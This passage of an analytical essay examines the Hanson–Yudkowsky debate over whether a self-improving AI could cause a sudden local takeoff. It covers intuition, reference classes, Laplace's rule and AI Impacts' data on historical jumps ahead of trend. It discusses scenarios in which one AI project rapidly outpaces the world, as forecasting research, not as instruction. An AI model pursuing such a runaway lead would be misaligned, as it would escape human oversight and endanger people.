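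Even if Bealer is right, this kind of evidence is of little use for forecasting. Understanding a concept helps you recognise what it applies to. If you understand the word "explosive", you know that a powder would count as one if it blew up, but you still have to test the powder to find out whether it will. Likewise, if you understand the word "superintelligent", you know that it would apply to a machine that had made itself far better than people at everything, but you can't tell from the concept how many further improvements each improvement would make possible. Cappelen's advice is more useful here, because following it means looking for an argument behind the intuition.

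#### When experts can trust their intuition

In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting a judgement that comes without an argument. The surroundings have to be regular enough to offer reliable clues, and the person needs enough practice and feedback to learn them. They agreed on this although they had started from opposite sides, Kahneman being known for studying how intuition goes wrong and Klein for studying firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly.

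An experienced fire commander can often sense that a building is about to collapse, because there are early signs and he has been to many fires. A stock trader is in a worse position, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Experts on world politics did no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling sure is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can't tell whether it came from skill.

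The arrival of machines smarter than people meets neither condition. It has never happened, so nobody has practised predicting it. Strong feelings about it, on either side, should therefore count for little.

Some of the smaller judgements in the debate are easier to defend. Hanson spent nine years as an AI researcher, until the early 1990s, and says he never saw the choice of overall design, or architecture, make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. AI researchers find out fairly quickly whether their programs work, so his judgement is probably good for the systems of that time. But Kahneman and Klein also found that expertise is often patchy, and that professionals skilled at one task may be overconfident about a similar one. Hanson's experience may be a poor guide to neural networks trained on a large part of the internet.

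We can judge how much evidence an intuition provides by comparing how often people would have it if it were right with how often they would have it if it were wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of informed people would find an intelligence explosion plausible if one were coming, and 40% would if one weren't. Someone who shares the intuition should then multiply the odds by 1.5, which would raise Hanson's 1% to about 1.5%. Reaching Yudkowsky's 10% would take an elevenfold increase in the odds.

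Hanson thinks many people would have this intuition whether or not it was true. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that people have an emotional attachment to the idea of intelligence, and that they picture it as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann so brilliant. They assume he was better at about five basic things rather than a hundred thousand small ones. Hanson suggests that academics are especially prone to this because they like to look for the simple essence of a subject. His explanation is plausible, but it can't show that the intuition is false. A similar explanation could be given for economists, who may expect smooth curves because they spend their careers looking at them.

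#### Thinking about distant things

Hanson also appeals to construal level theory. Trope and Liberman's *Temporal Construal* proposed that we tend to picture distant events through a few abstract features that capture their "perceived essence", and near events in more concrete detail. Hanson told AI Impacts that this makes people too confident in simple theories about the distant future. For example, they expect to have a happy marriage but aren't sure their current relationship will survive the week. He also pointed to a survey in which people expected computers to be able to do almost everything long before most people lost their jobs.

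The theory has since done badly in a large test. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, collected data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Participants thought about actions that were close or distant in some way, then chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of them, such as "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house" for locking a door. In a 1998 experiment, people who imagined the more distant future gave answers that were 0.92 standard deviations more abstract. In the new test the difference was 0.08 standard deviations, or about a third of one answer on a list of nineteen.

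The results for distance in space and for unlikely events were too small to distinguish from zero. Thinking about socially distant people seemed to make the answers *less* abstract, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for many of the abstract answers also sounding more positive.

Calderon and colleagues didn't test whether distance makes people overconfident. The odd survey answers still need an explanation, and Hanson may be right that people neglect messy details. But construal level theory now offers little support for his view. If the theory were true, it would also be a reason to distrust his own abstract claims about how innovation works.

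### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Mental test results also provide direct evidence on whether "intelligence" names anything more than an average. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and suggested that a general factor, which he called *g*, explained it. In large sets of tests, such a factor usually accounts for somewhat less than half of the differences in people's scores.

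Hanson's good reply is that scores would correlate even if the brain's modules varied independently, because most tasks use many modules. Suppose a brain has 100 equally important modules, and each task uses 50 of them at random. Any two tasks will share about 25 modules, and people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5. Yet this brain has no master ability. Improving one module by one standard deviation would raise the score on any task that uses it by only about 0.14 standard deviations, and half of all tasks wouldn't improve at all.

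Researchers have begun to ask the same question about AI models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found that 591 language models' scores on twelve tests rose and fell together, as people's do. Larger models tended to score higher on this general factor, with diminishing returns. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the results better than one. The two findings are compatible, because separate abilities can still be correlated. Models differ enormously in size and training, so the general factor may largely reflect how much computing power and data went into each one.

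Hanson wrote in 2011 that, apart from removing artificial limits, it is very hard to improve many different abilities at once. But developers of language models now do this routinely by training larger networks on more data, without building a separate module for each ability or needing a grand theory of intelligence. Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that general intelligence isn't a unified capacity, increasing one input can still raise many abilities together.

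However, this kind of generality does little to support the case for a local takeoff. Computing power is for sale, so a company's rivals can buy more of it too, and each further gain tends to cost more than the last. For one project to leap ahead, it would need something the others couldn't easily get, such as a secret insight.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. Evolution seems to have found it fairly quickly, and some people suspect that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, is already most of that algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and very few caused a large jump. If we already have the algorithm, the main remaining task is probably to get enough hardware to run it, and we would normally expect that to produce steady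 progress.

### Telling an intuition from a model

An argument can be about causes without containing any numbers. For example, if debris blocks the outlet of a dam and the river keeps rising, the water will eventually come over the top. That prediction rests on how water behaves, not on an intuition about the concept of a dam. Yudkowsky can defend his argument in the same way if it also reasons from causes.

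An argument that describes real causes should still hold when stated in different words, and it should fit past cases that nobody used to build it. Its supporters should also be able to say what would refute it. Both sides have trouble with some of these checks.

#### Rewording

Yudkowsky's argument can be stated without the word "intelligence". Once programs improve AI programs, improvements will multiply as long as *k*, the number of further improvements each one makes possible, stays above one. This is a clear claim about causes, so Hanson's word swap doesn't refute it. But the reworded version gives no reason to think that *k* will be above one. A reader can easily supply that step without noticing, by assuming that something intelligent enough would surely find a way.

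The sceptical argument has a similar problem with the word "technology", because its forecast depends too heavily on which description of AI we start with. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson starts from a scenario that treats AI like energy or transport. If we described AI as a new kind of worker or mind, it would seem more natural to compare it with the arrival of humans.

Hanson makes a more surprising comparison in a March 2023 interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He calls any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts", since it is much more capable than one person. Corporations improve themselves, but not very fast. Put plainly, large groups of people are slow to improve how they work. That is true, but it no longer sounds like evidence about machines. Hanson's own complaint about the word "intelligence" seems to apply to his use of "superintelligence"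 here.

His argument about averages depends much less on wording, because it doesn't require calling anything a technology. If a field has many parts that advance independently, their sudden advances mostly cancel out. With 10,000 equally important parts, progress in the whole field would vary only a hundredth as much as progress in a typical part. But this holds only if the parts are independent. More computing power improves many of them at the same time, and then the ups and downs no longer cancel out.

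#### Past cases

Yudkowsky based his argument on the origin of life and the human brain. When Hanson tested it against the fossil record, Yudkowsky replied that fossils were a poor measure and that he needed only a loose fit. He may be right, but in that case the argument has hardly been tested independently.

Hanson also told AI Impacts that the biggest jumps in the speed or efficiency of locomotives made up a small part of their total progress. Similarly, in every academic field, including mathematics, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He also mentioned AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. By one analysis, it was ahead of trend for its date but about on trend for the computing power it used.

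These cases come from different fields, so a pattern found in one can be tested in the next. But they all come from the last two centuries or so, when the world economy was already in its industrial growth mode, so they can't show whether the pattern holds when growth moves to a new rate. Someone who had studied only medieval tools would have had just as good a reason to expect gradual progress, and would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's own forecast allows for another such change, but a sceptic who relies only on recent technology could make the same mistake.

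#### What would refute each side

Hanson has described evidence that would change his mind. He told AI Impacts that the dispute is largely about how much difference a better architecture makes. A 10% improvement is worth having but changes little, while an architecture that makes a system ten or a hundred times better could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others. He suggested having people build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, and measuring whether architecture or effort matters more.

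He also gave Hanania a testable economic argument. Investors spend where a dollar buys the most improvement, until the returns there fall to about the same level as elsewhere. A small, unnoticed project that kept improving far faster than the rest of the world would be strong evidence against this, but in a very fast takeoff that evidence might arrive too late to be useful.

Yudkowsky's claim is harder to refute, because he expects progress to be either flat or explosive. If an AI fails to take off, he can say that it was still below the threshold. But if AI did most of the work of improving AI for many years and progress continued at the same steady percentage rate, that would count heavily against him, because he thought this would require a coincidence.

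## Which past events count as comparisons

Checking either argument against the past requires choosing which past cases to look at, and different choices can give very different forecasts. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. Records of all 60-year-old men give one figure, records of smokers a lower one, and records of marathon runners a higher one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Marathon runners who smoke would be a narrower class, but the insurer may have records of only three, which is too few to give a reliable figure.

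People usually see this as a problem for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of the other main accounts of probability face it as well, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. He suggests that we treat every probability as conditional. A man's chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes can then differ from his chance given that he runs, without contradiction. He concedes that we still have to work out which probability to act on.

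An insurer with thousands of customers can see after some years which way of sorting them best predicted their deaths. Nobody can do that for the arrival of machines smarter than people, because it will happen at most once.

### One question with three answers

A simple formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice matters. Suppose something has happened in *s* out of *n* past cases, and we know nothing else about it. Laplace's rule puts the chance that it will happen next time at

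(s + 1) / (n + 2)

To derive this, we start by treating every possible underlying rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. We then average these rates, weighting each by pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, the probability of the record at that rate. The result is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the sun has risen on each of the last 1,000 days, the chance that it will rise tomorrow is 1,001/1,002.

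The table applies the rule to three sets of past cases for the question of whether the next major technology will change how fast the world economy grows. Two of the sets consist of general-purpose technologies, meaning those that most of the economy uses, such as electricity.

| Past cases | Changed the growth rate | Laplace's rule | With a more sceptical start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten recent general-purpose technologies | 0 of 10 | 1/12 (8%) | 1/110 (0.9%) |
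| Twenty-four general-purpose technologies since prehistory | 2 of 24 | 3/26 (12%) | 3/124 (2.4%) |
| The arrival of humans, farming and industry | 3 of 3 | 4/5 (80%) | 4/103 (3.9%) |

The 80% figure is the easiest to dismiss. Humans, farming and industry are on that list because growth sped up when they arrived. A technology that left growth unchanged could not be on it, so we can't use the list to estimate how often that happens. The remaining 20% comes entirely from the imaginary failure in the formula.

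Hanson uses the three events differently, to estimate when the next transition is due and how big it will be. In 2008 he wrote that the world was perhaps overdue for one already, and would be substantially overdue in a century. His estimate of the timing depends on how long each period of steady growth lasts, and it doesn't require every new technology to have an 80% chance of ending one.

The figure for ten recent technologies has a less obvious flaw. If the list starts after the Industrial Revolution, it leaves out every known case of a technology that changed the growth rate. Someone estimating how often a volcano erupts would make the same mistake by counting only the years since its last eruption, which by definition contain no eruptions, however active the volcano is. A long quiet period since the last eruption is still some evidence that eruptions are rare, but it is much weaker evidence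 than if the same number of years had been picked at random and all turned out to be quiet.

The longer list is better because it includes technologies that were widely used, whether or not growth changed afterwards. But the count of two that changed the growth rate depends on how we divide up history. If we count the domestication of plants and of animals separately, and the steam engine and the factory separately, the count rises to four of the twenty-four, and the answer rises from 12% to 19%.

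The last column shows a problem with all three figures. With no past cases, Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, but hardly anyone thinks an unknown invention has an even chance of changing world growth. If we start from one chance in a hundred instead, by adding one imaginary success and ninety-nine imaginary failures, the 80% falls below 4%. With so few real cases, the starting guess matters as much as the choice of class.

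### When the causes change

Laplace's rule treats the next technology as one more draw from the same collection. Yudkowsky discusses whether that is reasonable for AI in his November 2008 post *The Weak Inside View*. He accepts the outside view for familiar projects such as new kitchens, but trusts only the weak inside view where the causes have changed. The weak inside view can support a loose conclusion such as "things should speed up", but not an estimate of how much. He also describes a strong inside view, for problems whose parts we can each predict precisely. For example, engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch, and they can check the design of a computer chip before making it.

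The evidence for the outside view comes mainly from familiar tasks. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline. In another study, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to be done more than a week early, while people who only gave a date expected to be done four days early. Both groups finished about three days before Christmas.

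Yudkowsky accepts these results. He compares predicting when a student will finish the next essay to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn. We don't need to know how the student works, because whatever caused the earlier delays is probably still there. But he doesn't think farming, industry and a self-improving AI came from the same barrel, because they differ from one another far more than one student's essays do.

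Yudkowsky's rule is to distrust any trend extended past a change in what produces it. His example is Moore's law, in the version where computing speed doubles every eighteen months. In 2008 he would not have bet against the trend continuing to 2015. But human engineers produced the trend, and they all thought at about the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over, they would do ten million years of thinking in ten calendar years. Moore's law would still predict that chips would get only about a hundred times faster in that time, the same as with human engineers. He wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if such minds made slower progress than people.

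A reader replied that the causes of Moore's law had been changing all along. Each generation of chips was harder to design, and engineers kept up the same pace by relying more and more on computers. This is a good objection to the rule as Yudkowsky stated it. The causes of nearly every long trend change somewhat, and the trend may continue because the changes offset each other. A millionfold speedup is so large that his conclusion still seems right, but the rule is a much weaker guide to the effects of an AI that makes engineers twice as productive.

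Yudkowsky also wondered how the two methods had done in past cases where they gave different answers, but he couldn't think of one. Reasoning about causes can fail during a big transition. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued from causes that population growth would keep most people poor, shortly before incomes in Britain began a rise that has lasted for two centuries.

#### The bomb that breaks the trend

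A later essay, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, objects that Hanson never gives a rule for when a historical trend applies. Suppose someone drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York, and we want to know whether it will kill everyone on Earth. The bomb would break the trend, because it would change the world economy within minutes, and Hanson expects the next big economic transition to take about a decade. But breaking the trend plainly has no bearing on whether people would survive. The essay suggests that we know this only because we have already thought about what bombs do, and that we then decide the trend is irrelevant and claim to have chosen the right reference class.

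That seems correct, and it supports Yudkowsky's view that we choose our comparisons by thinking about causes. But causal reasoning may not be enough to make a forecast. A commenter objects that the essay offers no other way to estimate how fast AI will develop, only an appeal to uncertainty. Physicists can calculate a bomb's blast and fallout, but nobody has an equally good theory of what a self-improving AI would do, so a forecaster who throws out the trend needs some other basis for an estimate.

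### What a shared name leaves out

In 2008 Hanson used the word "singularity" for the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and for the expected arrival of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky complained that this nearly settled the argument. Part of his complaint was about how the word affects the way people read the evidence, since once AI shares a name with three or four events that transformed growth, it seems natural to expect the same from AI. Hanson said he thought of these events as sudden increases in growth, and Yudkowsky asked whether he really wanted to rely on that. He had reason to ask, because the same feature made the 80% meaningless.

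Hanson had a better argument for his comparisons than the shared name. He pointed out that in Yudkowsky's own scenario, a stronger feedback loop suddenly increases growth in a largely self-contained system whose abilities depend mainly on what it knows, and that growth economists study this kind of system. He was also open to other ways of defining the class of comparable events.

This answer gives the comparison a better basis because it picks cases by how they work, but it would also produce a different list. Many systems have used their own knowledge to gain more knowledge without any sudden increase in growth. Engelbart's team built computer tools to help it build better tools, Lenat's Eurisko rewrote its own rules, and chip designers use today's chips to design the next ones. If the feedback loop makes a case similar, all of these belong on the list, and most of them count against a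 sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky can reply that people still did most of the thinking in each of them. That may be true, but he then has to explain how much of the thinking a machine must take over before the comparison stops applying.

Yudkowsky said he would rather not argue by analogy at all, but he also offered a class of his own, consisting of huge changes in how the world finds good designs. Its two members were the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. He concluded from them that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. This list has the same flaw as Hanson's, because both events were chosen for having been enormous. One of his critics instead compared the intelligence explosion with prophecies of a new world, which the critic said had never come true. Yudkowsky remarked that whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that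 it resembled their favourite example.

### Being unprecedented

In 2026 Hanson answered people who say that AI is too different from earlier changes to be judged by their record. He argued that the last few centuries have brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented by some measure. People who want to pause AI say that it may be smarter than we are, will change things faster, affects more of society or isn't made of DNA. Hanson rejects some of the alleged differences, such as the idea that AIs will merge into a single agent. He accepts that others are real, but doesn't see why they should take AI out of the class of big changes.

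If almost every big change was the first of its kind in some way, the fact that AI is also a first is almost no evidence about how it will turn out. The railway moved people faster than any horse, and the telegraph sent messages faster than any messenger, but these firsts didn't set either apart from other inventions.

Some differences matter more than others. Unusual tiles probably won't change how late a kitchen renovation runs, but putting the kitchen on a submarine might. A forecast of growth should consider whether a new technology changes whatever has kept growth steady. People did the inventing in every case on Hanson's list, so a machine that could do it instead would differ in a way that plausibly affects the forecast, while merely lacking DNA would not. The argument therefore defeats the general claim that AI is new, but each specific difference still needs to be examined.

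Hanson was mainly writing about whether to block AI. He thinks that regions that blocked big changes have done badly on average, and he gives nuclear power as the classic example of a blocked change. He therefore wants concrete reasons to expect AI to be unusually dangerous. One reader replied that opponents of a change usually win when they are right. The changes that went ahead would then be a favourable sample, since many of the worst ideas were blocked. In the extreme case, a change that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so we can't estimate the likelihood of extinction from a list of changes that people survived.

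The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, sees a similar selection in the stories people tell about the present. When they are uncertain, they reach for a historical parallel, and the story they end up with has an unstated but comforting ending. People who warn of a new fascism know that the old one lost, and people who compare AI with the nuclear arms race know that the world survived it. Tooze notices that people talk about the Manhattan Project more readily than about Hiroshima. He thinks this leads them to underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

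His main example is the claim that the race to build AI repeats the Manhattan Project. He argues that the economics are completely different, because private fortunes, junk bonds and complicated financing are paying for AI. He cites a colleague's point that cancelling the bomb in the 1940s would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might.

Tooze and Hanson disagree less than they seem to. Tooze is criticising comparisons with single episodes, which a writer can choose for their endings, while Hanson is talking about the average of many changes. Historical comparisons are not always comforting. Hanson's comparison with farming and industry led him to predict an economy that doubles every few weeks, and Yudkowsky's comparison with the origin of life is not comforting either. Tooze reaches his own conclusion by comparing AI with the Manhattan Project and finding a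 difference that affects how easily anyone could stop. A single comparison can be useful in this way even when it is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Who has to supply the evidence

The choice of comparison class also determines how much evidence each side needs. Someone who starts at a 12% probability needs evidence that favours the forecast by more than seven to one to reach even odds, while someone who starts at one in a thousand needs about a thousand to one.

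Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls this the burden of proof in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He was writing about AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In 2021 he gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. The idea had seemed too wild to him at first, and he tried to work out why. He decided that when a claim sounds too wild, there is usually some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good arguments that her company will be the next Google, but almost none of the perhaps millions of start-ups become anything like Google.

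He then applied several of these simple views to AI. One starts from the number of centuries humans have existed, which is between 500 and 50,000, depending on whom we count as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

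Karnofsky replies that if billions of years lie ahead, we are living very near the beginning, when the most important choices might well occur. He supposes that people or their successors will settle the galaxy some time in the next 100,000 years, which would give each of those thousand centuries a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which settlement starts. He admits that this is still only about a hundredth of his own estimate for this century, so he needs other evidence.

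#### Counting the years of trying

Another simple view is based only on how long people have been trying to build such an AI and whether they have succeeded. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors*, which Karnofsky summarises, develops this idea at length. It adapts Laplace's reasoning about the sunrise to AI, treating each further year of failure like another sunrise.

Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate. If research began in 1956 and had failed for 65 years by 2021, the chance of success is 1 in 67 in the following year and about 19% by 2036. But the same rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research, which is absurd. If we set the first-year chance at 1 in 100 instead, the chance of success by 2036 falls to about 8%.

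The report's own, more elaborate method also gives a best guess of 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a best guess of 20% by 2100. The date when people started working towards AI matters less than one might expect, because even if we assume they have been at it for 10,000 years, a large share of all the research time and computing power will fall within the coming decades.

These figures are estimates of what someone should have believed in 2021 if they knew nothing about progress in AI. They are a starting point, which evidence about what AI systems can do should raise or lower. They are an answer to the objection that decades of failure make success unlikely, because a few decades is a short time to have been trying. But they are only about when such an AI will arrive, and don't support the further claim that its arrival would transform growth.

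Karnofsky looks to economic history. Growth has been fairly steady for two hundred years, which makes a sudden change look unlikely, but over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated. One extrapolation of the longer record places explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He uses it mainly to show that a change in growth is less outlandish than it seems to people familiar only with the last two centuries, and he doesn't rely on the dates.

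In *Making AI Inevitable*, Mark Fisher and Severini (2025) treat this choice of time frame as one of the main things dividing believers in transformative AI from sceptics. They think the dispute is more about how people understand history than about the technology. They also place a heavier burden of proof than Karnofsky does on people who expect AI to transform society, particularly those who call that transformation inevitable.

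One of their examples shows that a longer view isn't automatically better. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how fast coal extraction was doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams confidently extended a long trend with little idea what was causing it or what might stop it.

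### Matching the class to the question

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". By then people used it for extending a trend, deferring to the majority of experts and doubting anything that sounds strange, as well as for forecasting from similar cases. The essay and shopping studies support only forecasts from similar cases, but the shared name makes the other methods seem well supported too. His advice is sound and would have helped in this debate, where Hanson's dramatic forecast and a sceptic's forecast of business as usual are both called the outside view. Someone who had to say "I am extending a trend through three points" would probably sound less sure.

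Listing the cases also makes it easier to see whether they suit the question. A good comparison class has a membership rule that we could apply without knowing how each case turned out. It includes cases where the result occurred and cases where it didn't, and its members share the causes we think produce that result. It also has enough members for us to hide a few, predict them from the rest and check the predictions. These aims often conflict. The cases most like a self-improving AI are few and badly documented, while most of the well-documented ones are things like cars and computer chips.

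The best class of past events depends on the question. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry are reasonable cases for estimating how large the next growth-rate transition would be if one occurred. All three were transitions, but that isn't a problem here because the question already assumes a transition. Three cases are still too few for a precise answer. The long list of general-purpose technologies is better for judging whether the next major technology will cause a transition at all, because it includes technologies that didn't cause one.

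Assessing a local takeoff requires different evidence, because none of the lists so far records how big a lead anyone had. The closest available evidence is measurements of individual technologies, such as the speed of ships or the power of explosives. There are many such measurements, and researchers can choose which to study before they know whether any contains a sudden jump.

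## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

The largest collection of such measurements comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) covers 38 trends, from building height to particle accelerator energy. Twenty of them jumped more than ten years ahead of trend at least once, and fifteen jumped more than a hundred years ahead. That is far more than the sceptical argument suggests, but the researchers were looking for jumps, and their results depend a good deal on what they measured.

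### Measuring a jump in years

The group measures a jump by how many extra years the old trend would have needed to make the same progress. Suppose a machine's output stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. If a new design now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

AI Impacts (2019) notes an odd result of subtracting the years that passed. If a record stands for a century and someone then makes all the missing progress at once, the method does not count this as a jump, although it would have looked like one to people at the time.

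The researchers also had to decide whether each trend was a straight line or an exponential curve, and many were too short or noisy to tell. They therefore called a jump "robust" only if it seemed clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| | More than 10 years | More than 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with any jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
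| Trends with a robust jump | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

One event can cause jumps in several trends, and only ten events account for the 14 robust jumps of more than a century. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first working telegraph cable across the Atlantic
- the second one, eight years later
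- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- the George Washington Bridge
- the first nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 degrees above absolute zero

Some famous inventions did not clearly jump ahead of trend. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are poor.

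### The bomb and the chess program

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, doubling about once every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 times takes just over eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old rate. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years.

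If we draw the old trend as a straight line instead, the bomb is about three million years early. The exact number therefore means little, but no reasonable extension of the trend would have predicted the bomb.

Rough cost figures show no sign that nuclear weapons made explosions cheaper, let alone that they were thousands of years ahead of trend on cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with the cost of the Manhattan Project included. The TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

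The jump in weapons happened because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Yudkowsky had a different jump in mind when he compared an intelligence explosion to Fermi's reactor. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that his analogy concerns how quickly a single pile of uranium goes from almost inert to highly reactive.

The rating of the best chess program rose steadily from 1984 to 2018. Its most noticeable departure from trend, around 2008, put it only about four years ahead. Particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables also improved without jumping as much as ten years ahead of trend.

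### Which measures jump

Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in what AI Impacts calls "product features", such as the size of a ship, which are good to have but aren't the main point of the product. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, up from a previous record of about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Engineers could perhaps have built both much earlier if anyone had wanted them.

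The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages that was much faster than ships, which took over a week, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

Other jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. Early aeroplanes were no faster than ocean liners, and they improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly that far. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone could have predicted this by following the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from the transatlantic record alone. An AI system might likewise improve for years at parts of a job and then, once it can do the last part, suddenly do the whole job much faster than people.

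### Correcting for the search

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking the public and offering a bounty, and by searching for images of abrupt graphs. Because it was looking for jumps, the group treats its figures as a rough upper limit on how often other trends jump. Still, Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, because some turned up where nobody was looking for them.

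In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by reading about 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including condoms, roller coasters and radar. He thought that 19 had jumped ahead of trend at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies.

This sample is less biased, but Sempere relied on his own judgement rather than measurements, and some of his choices are doubtful. For example, he counts the transistor as a big jump, probably because of the MOSFET, the type now used in computer chips. But according to William Nordhaus's figures, the amount of computation a dollar buys grew at almost the same rate before and after the MOSFET was invented in 1959.

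The 24% also covers each technology's whole history, while the dispute about AI mainly concerns a jump around the time machines match people. Sempere guesses that about one technology in ten would show a large, robust jump under a stricter test, and that each of those has about a 1% chance of jumping in any given year. That gives a random technology roughly a 1% chance of such a jump per decade. For AI, he raises the two figures to 30% and 2%, based on his experience as a forecaster, which gives about 5.5% per decade.

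These numbers fall in the same range as the 2008 estimates for a local takeoff, but a takeoff also requires the leading project to stay ahead after the jump. When the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic jumped about 500 years ahead of trend. The United States first launched its own intercontinental missile the same year.

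### Many small advances

Hanson's case against a local takeoff also rests on evidence that most innovation comes in small pieces. Yudkowsky had said that AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed its predecessors at Go without studying human games, supported his view over Hanson's. Hanson replied in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* by comparing it to a large earthquake. He argued that one large earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how common they are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

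He suggested using citations as a test. If AI research advances in unusually large lumps, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. He expected to find nothing unusual, because earlier research had found that citations in nearly all fields follow the same curve once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year.

Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, had already checked this claim in 184 fields. They set a threshold that 10% of all papers exceed and measured the share of papers above it in each field. If every field followed the same curve, chance alone would put about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%. They found 55, ranging from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. The curve therefore varies between fields, but the differences are fairly modest, and Hanson's argument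 needs only a rough similarity.

Citations are more concentrated than "many small advances" might suggest. In one published fit, which excludes uncited papers, the top 10% starts at 2.25 times the average number of citations. On that curve, no single paper dominates, but the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations and the top 10% receive about 44%.

Hanson also notes that citations could mislead if they depend on how a paper ranks in its field rather than on how big an advance it reports. Lumpy and smooth fields would then have similar citation curves, because every field has a best paper of the year, whether it contains a revolution or a minor improvement, and only so many researchers to cite it. Hanson thinks this is unlikely and would want clear evidence for it. But Waltman and colleagues found that the most uneven fields tend to be those where papers receive few citations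 overall, so the numbers probably reflect citing habits to some extent.

He gave his other example, the steady improvement of locomotives, from memory in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts and didn't name a dataset. The group's measurements are better evidence for his view. On average, robust jumps of more than a century ahead of trend made up 14% of a trend's total progress, even though the researchers had favoured trends that looked jumpy. In the trends with at least one such jump, the share was 38%.

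### When jumps average out

Hanson argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that jumps in narrow fields average out over fields as wide as "energy" or "mental tasks". Whether they do depends on how the parts of a field combine.

Suppose a field has 100 equally important parts that each improve by 5% a year, and one of them suddenly jumps a hundred years ahead, which makes that part about 130 times better.

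| How the parts combine | How far ahead the whole field moves |
|---|---|
| The field's progress is the average of its parts' progress | 1 year |
| A job needs all 100 parts, one after another, for equal times | about 11 weeks |
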